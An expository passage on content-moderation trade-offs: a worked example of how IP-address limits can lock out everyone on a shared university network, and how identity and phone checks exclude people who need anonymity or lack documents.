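Since accounts are cheap, a platform may prefer to limit devices or internet addresses, but people share both. Suppose 200 forum members use the same university network, each writes one acceptable post a day, and the filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of them. The network's address would collect about two strikes a day, so a limit of five would cut off all 200 members in about three days. Niverthi and colleagues also say that shared addresses cause errors in investigations of ban evasion, because two people in the same place can look like one.

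The forum could avoid most of this if a shared address triggered only mild measures, such as a short delay for new accounts. The delay would slow down a seller who opens ten accounts in one evening from the same address without affecting established members on that network.

Identity checks are less likely to confuse one person with another, but they exclude people who can't safely give their names. Wikipedia doesn't require personal details, partly because some contributors could lose their careers or their safety if others found out who they were. Someone who writes about sexual assault or criticises a government may have the same reason to stay anonymous, and a promise to store identity documents securely may not be enough. The checks also exclude people who have no valid document. Phone checks cause a milder form of the same problem wherever buying a SIM card requires photo identification.

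Requiring identification therefore makes sense only for capabilities that could do serious harm and that few people need. A forum that required passports to stop ticket resale would probably lose more honest members than resellers.
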